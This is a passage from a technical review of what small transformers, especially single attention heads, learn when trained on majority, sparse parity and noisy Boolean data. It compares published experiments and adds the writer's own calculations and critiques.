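The two-head model starts with the rule for combining the relevant bits already fixed, and the gradient depends on that rule. If the prediction were $c\,z\tilde z$ with a trainable factor $c$ that starts at −1, the first step would push attention away from the relevant pair, as it does for a quadratic layer with a negative coefficient. Training would have to make $c$ positive before the heads could find the support, and the gradient on $c$ is only of order $1/n^2$ near uniform attention.

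In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments on the parity of three bits, success became sensitive to the size of the model when they trained the readout. Their proof doesn't extend easily to three bits, even with the readout frozen as a product of three heads, because the signal at uniform attention falls to $4/n^3$ and three starting vectors cannot all be opposites of one another.

Specifying the frozen readout takes only 8 bits, because there are 256 Boolean functions of three bits. But a correct frozen readout is a decisive hint for a gradient learner, because it fixes the direction in which every score moves. Unlike intermediate targets, which reveal which positions matter, the readout reveals only what to do with those positions, and it is the same for every support.

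## What small trained models find on majority, sparse parity and noisy data

The theorems about training rely on freezing part of the model, using exact averages or considering very long inputs. Experiments show what standard training does on short strings, but most use many heads, so their results describe whole transformers rather than a single head. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares a three-layer transformer with feed-forward networks. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process the bits one at a time and carry a memory forward. The table lists the transformers in these two studies and three others.

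| Study | Task | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What transformers learn when they solve majority* | majority of the whole string | 1 | 1 |
| Barak and colleagues | parity of 2 to 4 hidden bits | 1 | 128 |
| Chiang and Cholak | parity of the whole string | 2 | 2 |
| Paren | parity of half the bits | 3 | 20 by default |
| Peters and colleagues | majority, parity and random functions of hidden bits | 1 to 6 | 2, 4 or 8 |

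### One head trained on majority

*What transformers learn when they solve majority* is the only single-head study in the table. It is a small, informal write-up by one author, published online in February 2026. The model represents each bit as a single number and has no position vectors or feed-forward layer. Every token acts as a query, and the model averages the head's outputs over all positions, then applies a linear threshold to get the answer.

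The author trained this model on 1,000 random strings of 11 bits for 20 passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.01. They ran each setting with 10 random seeds and used 200 new strings for each test. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients, all 10 models reached 100 per cent accuracy on strings of length 301. With plain SGD, accuracy stayed at chance.

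As the vectors grew, SGD began to learn at 15 dimensions and levelled off at about 95 per cent. Adam's results were perfect up to 52 dimensions but then became unreliable, with six of the 10 runs failing at 1,024 dimensions. The optimiser is called Adam in the set-up but AdamW in these results. AdamW is a variant that also shrinks the weights at every step.

The author suggests that SGD does poorly because pairs of equal bits and pairs of unequal bits give opposing signals. The step size could matter just as much, because the model's output multiplies an embedding, a value weight and a classifier weight. When all three start small, their gradients are small too, and plain SGD moves slowly. The write-up includes no search over learning rates for SGD. Logistic regression learns majority easily, so the failure is better explained by this training setting than by the difficulty of the task.

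Because every vector is a single number, two scores describe the whole attention pattern, one between equal bits and one between unequal bits. In all 10 softmax runs on odd-length strings, the score was about +0.55 for equal bits and −0.55 for unequal ones. With this gap of 1.10, each token gives about three times as much weight to a token of its own value as to one of the other value. None of these runs came near the uniform head that Merrill and colleagues built by hand, which has a gap of zero.

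The author lists the lack of a theory for this result as an open problem, but a short calculation suggests why the gap is 1.10. Let a 1 contribute +1 and a 0 contribute −1, let $r$ be the fraction of ones, and let $\alpha$ be the factor by which a token favours its own value. A token whose bit is 1 then outputs

$$g(r)=\frac{\alpha r-(1-r)}{\alpha r+(1-r)},$$

and a token whose bit is 0 outputs $-g(1-r)$. Averaging over positions gives $r\,g(r)-(1-r)\,g(1-r)$. This is zero at $r=1/2$, where its slope is

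$$\frac{2(\alpha^2+4\alpha-1)}{(\alpha+1)^2}.$$

The slope is 2 for uniform attention ($\alpha=1$), rises to 2.5 at $\alpha=3$, and falls back towards 2 as $\alpha$ grows further. The maximum is at a gap of $\ln 3\approx1.10$, the value that training reached. The learned head therefore separates nearly tied strings better than the uniform head. This is a likely explanation, not a proof, because the calculation holds the size of the contributions fixed, while training can also enlarge them.

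The calculation also shows that this experiment depends little on attention. When $\alpha$ is very large, each token attends only to tokens of its own value and outputs that value. The average over positions is then $2r-1$, the same as with uniform attention. Averaging over positions is enough to count the ones, so the task does not require any particular attention pattern.

The theorem that one head computes only linear threshold functions assumes a fixed query token, so it also does not apply to a model with this averaging. With $\alpha=0.1$, each token attends more to tokens of the opposite value, and the averaged output for three bits is −1, +0.14, −0.14 and +1 for inputs with zero, one, two and three ones. Thresholding this output at zero gives the parity of the three bits, which a single head with a fixed query cannot compute.

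For any $\alpha\ge1$, the output has the right sign at every length, so success on long strings depends only on where the threshold lies. Any threshold on $r$ between 5/11 and 6/11 classifies every 11-bit string correctly, but a threshold just below 6/11 would give only about 55 per cent accuracy at length 301. The perfect scores at that length mean training placed the threshold within about 0.002 of one half. A threshold near one half is natural for random strings of odd length, because swapping all zeros and ones leaves their distribution unchanged and reverses every label.

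The author also trained with saturated attention, the version in Merrill and colleagues' theory, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Only 5 of 10 runs succeeded on odd-length strings, but training became reliable with 10,000 to 30,000 strings. One of the successful runs ended with a gap of 0.09, close to that of the uniform head.

### What tied strings do to majority

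A string of even length can have equal numbers of ones and zeros, and the author labeled these ties 0. The author trained on five kinds of data and tested every model at length 100, again with 10 runs each.

| Training strings | Ties | Mean accuracy at length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | none | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 70.9% |
| Even length, ties removed, labels balanced | none | 95.8% |
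| Even length, ties removed, labels unbalanced | none | 95.8% |
| Even length, extra ties, labels balanced | 30% | 54.5% |

Ties cause the drop, since neither even length nor unbalanced labels lowers accuracy without them. According to the author, a tied string gives no net push towards favouring equal values, and its label conflicts with any solution that favours them. A control experiment on OR also points to ties, since OR has no undefined cases and training on even lengths worked as well as training on odd ones.

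A misplaced threshold would explain most of the same numbers. At length 12, a string with six ones is labelled 0 and a string with seven is labelled 1, so a natural threshold lies halfway between, at 6.5/12 or about 0.54. At length 100, this threshold misclassifies strings with 51 to 54 ones, which make up 28 per cent of random strings. The predicted accuracy is therefore 72 per cent, close to the measured 70.9. The model would have fitted its training data correctly but applied the wrong fraction to longer strings. This would also explain why the accuracy of models trained on even lengths falls steadily as test strings get longer.

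The threshold explanation does not account for the last row. Its 54.5 per cent accuracy is about what a model gets by always answering 0 at length 100, so those runs may have learned nothing useful, which fits the author's explanation. Measuring accuracy at the training length would distinguish the two explanations, because a misplaced threshold does not lower accuracy there.

Even the scores near 96 per cent probably come from ties rather than errors on majority itself. About 8 per cent of random strings of length 100 are ties. If the test also labels them 0, a model with an almost perfect threshold gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on a tiny offset in the threshold. If models split evenly between these outcomes, their average score is 96 per cent.

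### Sparse parity: a plateau and a sudden jump

In 2022, Barak and colleagues ran the parity experiments that became the model for later work. They trained many small networks on the parity of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits among $n$ = 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. At the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. This held for every task size, loss function and type of initial weights, and for 15 network designs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$ with an exponent proportional to $k$, close to what the statistical query bound predicts.

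For most designs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly to 100 per cent. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that training was not searching at random for the right support, although such a search would produce the same kind of curve. A random search would succeed most often at the very start, but none of a million runs finished early. Runs that shared their initial weights but used different examples took similar times. Networks of up to three million units were not much faster than those of moderate size, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of units.

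Their PolyNet, a model that multiplies $k$ linear functions of the input, shows how steady progress can produce a plateau. Suppose the input has 48 bits in three groups of 16, with one relevant bit in each group, and every weight starts at 1. For a simple loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the average gradient changes only the three relevant weights. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. All three stay equal, so $w'=w^2$ and $w=1/(1-t)$.

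At $t=0.5$, the relevant weights have only doubled, and the model gets 47 per cent of strings wrong. The error is 33 per cent at $t=0.75$ and reaches zero by $t=0.94$. For longer inputs, the relevant weights must outgrow a larger number of irrelevant ones before the output changes noticeably, so the flat stretch takes up a larger share of training. Barak and colleagues prove that, for $k\ge3$, this share approaches 100 per cent as the groups grow.

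*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern inside networks trained on tasks that included the parity of 3 hidden bits among 40. It examined each network's final linear layer separately from the layers before it. The representation in the earlier layers improved gradually well before accuracy on new strings jumped, while the final layer fitted the training strings too early.

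The transformer in Barak and colleagues' study had one attention layer with 128 heads, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a feed-forward layer. It was less robust than most of their other networks and needed batches of at least 16 examples. They trained it with Adam because with SGD it learned only a few of the smallest tasks. Since each head starts from different random weights, 128 heads may succeed where one would not, but their experiments do not test this. Wen and colleagues' transformer is more relevant to the single-head case because it had one layer and one head. It failed on four or more hidden bits when trained without written steps.

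### When more training examples make a transformer slower

Paren trained a small transformer, with three layers of 20 heads, on the parity of a random half of the input bits. Training used AdamW with batches of 256 examples for a fixed 10,000 steps, and each result is an average over at least five runs. The last column of the table instead shows runs with 1.25 steps per training example, or about 320 passes over the dataset, whatever its size.

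| Training examples $N$ | $n=12$ | $n=16$ | $n=18$ | $n=18$, steps scaled with $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 90% | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 98% | 74% | 50% | 100% |
| Fresh examples at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |

With a fixed training budget, accuracy on new strings first rises with the number of examples and then falls. For 18 bits and 2,400 examples, the transformer fitted 99 per cent of the training strings but had memorised them. With 80,000 examples, it fitted only 51 per cent, so it had learned almost nothing within the budget.

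Scaling the number of training steps with the dataset size removes most of the problem. The longest parity the transformer learned reliably rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. Some slowdown remained at 22 bits, where training accuracy was 90 per cent with 24,000 examples but 77 per cent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Accuracy on new strings was still higher with the larger set, at 70 per cent against 60. Paren therefore stresses that the finding is about the speed of training, not the best accuracy a dataset allows.

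Paren attributes the slowdown to the diversity of the examples, but the results for 12 bits suggest that this cannot be the whole cause. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit strings. A fixed set of 80,000 random examples contains virtually all of them, and so does a stream of fresh examples, in which each string appears about 625 times over 10,000 steps. Yet accuracy was 98 per cent with the fixed set and 50 per cent with fresh examples.

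The fixed set differs from fresh examples in how often each string occurs. In the fixed set, some strings appear 15 times and others 25 times, and these counts stay the same throughout training. The unequal counts create accidental correlations of about $1/\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or 0.0035, between the label and groups of bits. With fresh examples, such correlations change at every step and average out. Paren cites 2026 work by Liu and colleagues that attributes faster training on small repeated datasets partly to sampling biases, and the 12-bit results fit that account. Sampling biases may also explain why Wen and colleagues found that a transformer learned a parity from 50,000 stored strings but not from a million.

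Paren also tried starting with less data. With 80,000 examples and a fixed budget, the best of three schedules used only a tenth of the examples for the first 90 per cent of the steps and the full set for the rest.

With three layers and the same budget, the feed-forward networks learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. A feed-forward network with about 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with 8 bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar's theory favours attention for long inputs, but at these sizes the feed-forward networks needed fewer parameters and less computation.

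The two architectures were not trained under matched conditions. The default transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network, a lower learning rate, and regularisation that the feed-forward network lacked. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the attention heads, because each transformer layer also contained a feed-forward part. Paren suggests that attention finds the relevant positions quickly only when the gradient is not too noisy, but did not measure the gradients. Whether a single head slows down in the same way remains untested.

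### A solution that training does not reach

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer with two layers of two heads that computes parity exactly, then trained networks of the same shape from random weights. These networks used vectors of 16 numbers, feed-forward layers of 64 units, layer normalisation and Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. They did not learn parity, and many other settings also failed.

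To see why, they started from their own solution and varied one weight, the one that computes the average number of ones. Its correct value is 1. If it is 1.02 and the string contains 50 ones, the network computes a count of 51, which is odd, so the answer is wrong. At 1.04 the count is 52 and the answer is right again. The loss therefore rises and falls repeatedly as the weight moves away from 1, and gradient descent that starts some distance away can stop in one of many other local minima. For a string with 500 ones, an error of 0.2 per cent is enough to reverse the answer.

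This result concerns two layers and one solution, and other solutions might be easier to reach. A single head followed by a zigzag feed-forward layer would have the same difficulty when many bits are relevant, because that layer must also distinguish neighbouring counts. With three relevant bits the difficulty is much smaller, since the count only ranges from 0 to 3.

Chiang and Cholak's models did learn FIRST, the parity of a single relevant bit, but they often failed on strings longer than those they were trained on. After training on strings of length 10, their average accuracy over 20 runs was barely better than guessing at length 1,000. To keep the other bits from outweighing the first, its score must exceed theirs by 2.2 for $n=10$ and by 6.9 for $n=1{,}000$, and short training strings require only the smaller margin. Multiplying all scores by $\ln n$ gave perfect accuracy at length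 1,000 for every training length tested.

### Majority and parity from noisy inputs

Peters and colleagues studied noise in the inputs. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped each input bit with probability $p$, and trained on the noisy string with the original label. They then tested the model on clean strings.

For each function and noise rate, the experiments used 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, with random initial weights and settings drawn from ranges that had worked on clean data. The majority tasks had 5 relevant bits among 20, 5 among 40 and 3 among 50, with 2,000 training examples each. On clean data, both kinds of network learned these tasks reliably. Gradient training can therefore find the relevant bits of a majority at these sizes, contrary to what the false majority theorem would suggest. However, the transformers had at least two heads and a feed-forward layer,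 so these results don't directly test a single head.

At modest noise rates, the median transformer beat the best of the 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. The parity task, which had 5,000 examples and 4 relevant bits out of 20, was harder, and many transformer and LSTM runs failed. Some transformers still learned the parity from noisy inputs, but almost no LSTM did.

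Input noise acts on parity exactly like label noise. Flipping a relevant bit reverses the parity, so the label still matches the noisy string only if the number of flips on the support is even. The probability of this is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+(1-2p)^k\big).$$

For $k=4$ and $p=0.1$, the true parity function labels 70 per cent of the noisy strings correctly, so about 30 per cent of the labels are effectively wrong. It is still the best predictor for those strings, so minimising the error on noisy data leads to the right function. The same is true of majority on an odd number of bits.

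### Why random functions fail

Most functions lack this property. Given a noisy string, the best predictor outputs the most probable answer for the original string, which can differ from the target function's value on the noisy string. For example, with AND on three bits and a noise rate of 0.3, a noisy string of 111 was originally 111 with probability $0.7^3$, or 34 per cent. Since this is below one half, the best predictor outputs 0 for every string. The table shows this case and three others, with accuracies calculated over all clean strings.

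| Target function | Noise rate | Best predictor from noisy inputs | Its accuracy on clean strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, or majority on an odd number of bits | any below 0.5 | the target itself | 100% |
| AND of 3 bits | 0.3 | always 0 | 87.5% |
| Majority of 4 bits, with ties labelled 1 | 0.32 | OR of the 4 bits | 75% |
| Exactly 3 or 4 ones among 8 bits | 0.2 | 2, 3 or 4 ones among 8 bits | 89% |

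Peters and colleagues tested models on the majority of 4 hidden bits among 30, with ties labelled 1. At a noise rate of 0.32, transformers typically failed to learn this function, and their advantage over LSTMs almost disappeared. The calculated error on the noisy data is lower for OR than for majority, which explains the failure.

They then drew 3,200 random functions, each depending on 5 to 7 hidden bits out of 10, with noise rates from 0 to 0.3 and 5,000 training examples per function. The transformers overfitted little and came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but generally failed on clean ones. They failed most where the best predictor for noisy strings differed most from the target function.

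The best predictor is usually the simpler function, in the sense that fewer single-bit flips change its answer. A random function of $k$ bits has an average sensitivity of about $k/2$. Peters and colleagues calculate that for large $k$ the best predictor's average sensitivity is about

$$\frac k\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right),$$

which is $0.34k$ at a noise rate of 0.2. In several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits, they found none whose best predictor was more sensitive than the function itself. The rule does have exceptions, and one is a linear threshold function of six bits, which a single head could represent.

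### The bias towards low sensitivity

According to Peters and colleagues, the failure occurs because the best predictor is simpler than the target and transformers are biased towards simple functions. The evidence for this bias comes from an earlier paper, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which found that transformers with random weights lean more towards low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs do. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. On sparse functions with some wrong labels, transformers generalised almost perfectly while LSTMs overfitted.

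Hahn and Rofin offer a theoretical reason in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). Part of their proof bounds how much individual input bits can influence softmax attention weights, for all but a small share of random inputs. In the simplest case, a head with uniform attention, flipping one bit moves the output by only $1/n$. Unless later layers greatly amplify such small changes, most flips don't change the answer.

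Low sensitivity helps when noise appears only at test time. If a model is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of clean strings, its error on noisy strings is at most $\epsilon$ plus $p$ times the model's average sensitivity. With $p=0.05$, noise adds at most about 9 percentage points of error for a majority of 5 bits and 20 for a parity of 4 bits. Noise during training, by contrast, changes which function has the lowest loss.

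The experiments on random functions cannot show whether a model finds the best predictor through a bias towards simple functions or through minimising error, because a learner without that bias would also reach it by minimising error on noisy data. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target whose best predictor is simpler than the target but hardly more accurate. They chose "exactly 3 or 4 ones among 8 hidden bits" with a noise rate of 0.2.

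On noisy strings, this target has an accuracy of about 62.0 per cent, and the best predictor about 62.4. The 10,000 training examples barely distinguish the two, because they give accuracy only to within about half a percentage point. The target has an average sensitivity of 3.5, and the best predictor 2.6. In 19 runs, transformers moved towards the simpler function, while LSTMs memorised the training strings. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term penalising low sensitivity, transformers learned the target, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the bias towards simpler functions affects which function training finds.

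Paren found a similar trade-off with noisy labels on parity. Transformers were more robust than feed-forward networks to wrong labels but less robust to longer parities. Only the transformers used weight decay and dropout, which may account for some of their robustness to wrong labels. Paren also trained both kinds of network on data with five easy clues that each matched the label 60 per cent of the time and one parity that always matched it. With fresh examples, feed-forward networks improved, while transformers often did worse and missed the longer parities.

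All these comparisons involve several heads or a feed-forward layer. For a single head with a fixed query token and a linear readout, low sensitivity is a strict limit, not just a bias. Such a head computes a linear threshold function, and no linear threshold function has a higher average sensitivity than majority. On 21 bits, majority's average sensitivity is 3.7, compared with about 10.5 for a random function. On 8 bits the limit is 2.2, so the head cannot represent the target in the 8-bit experiment or the simpler function that the transformers learned instead.
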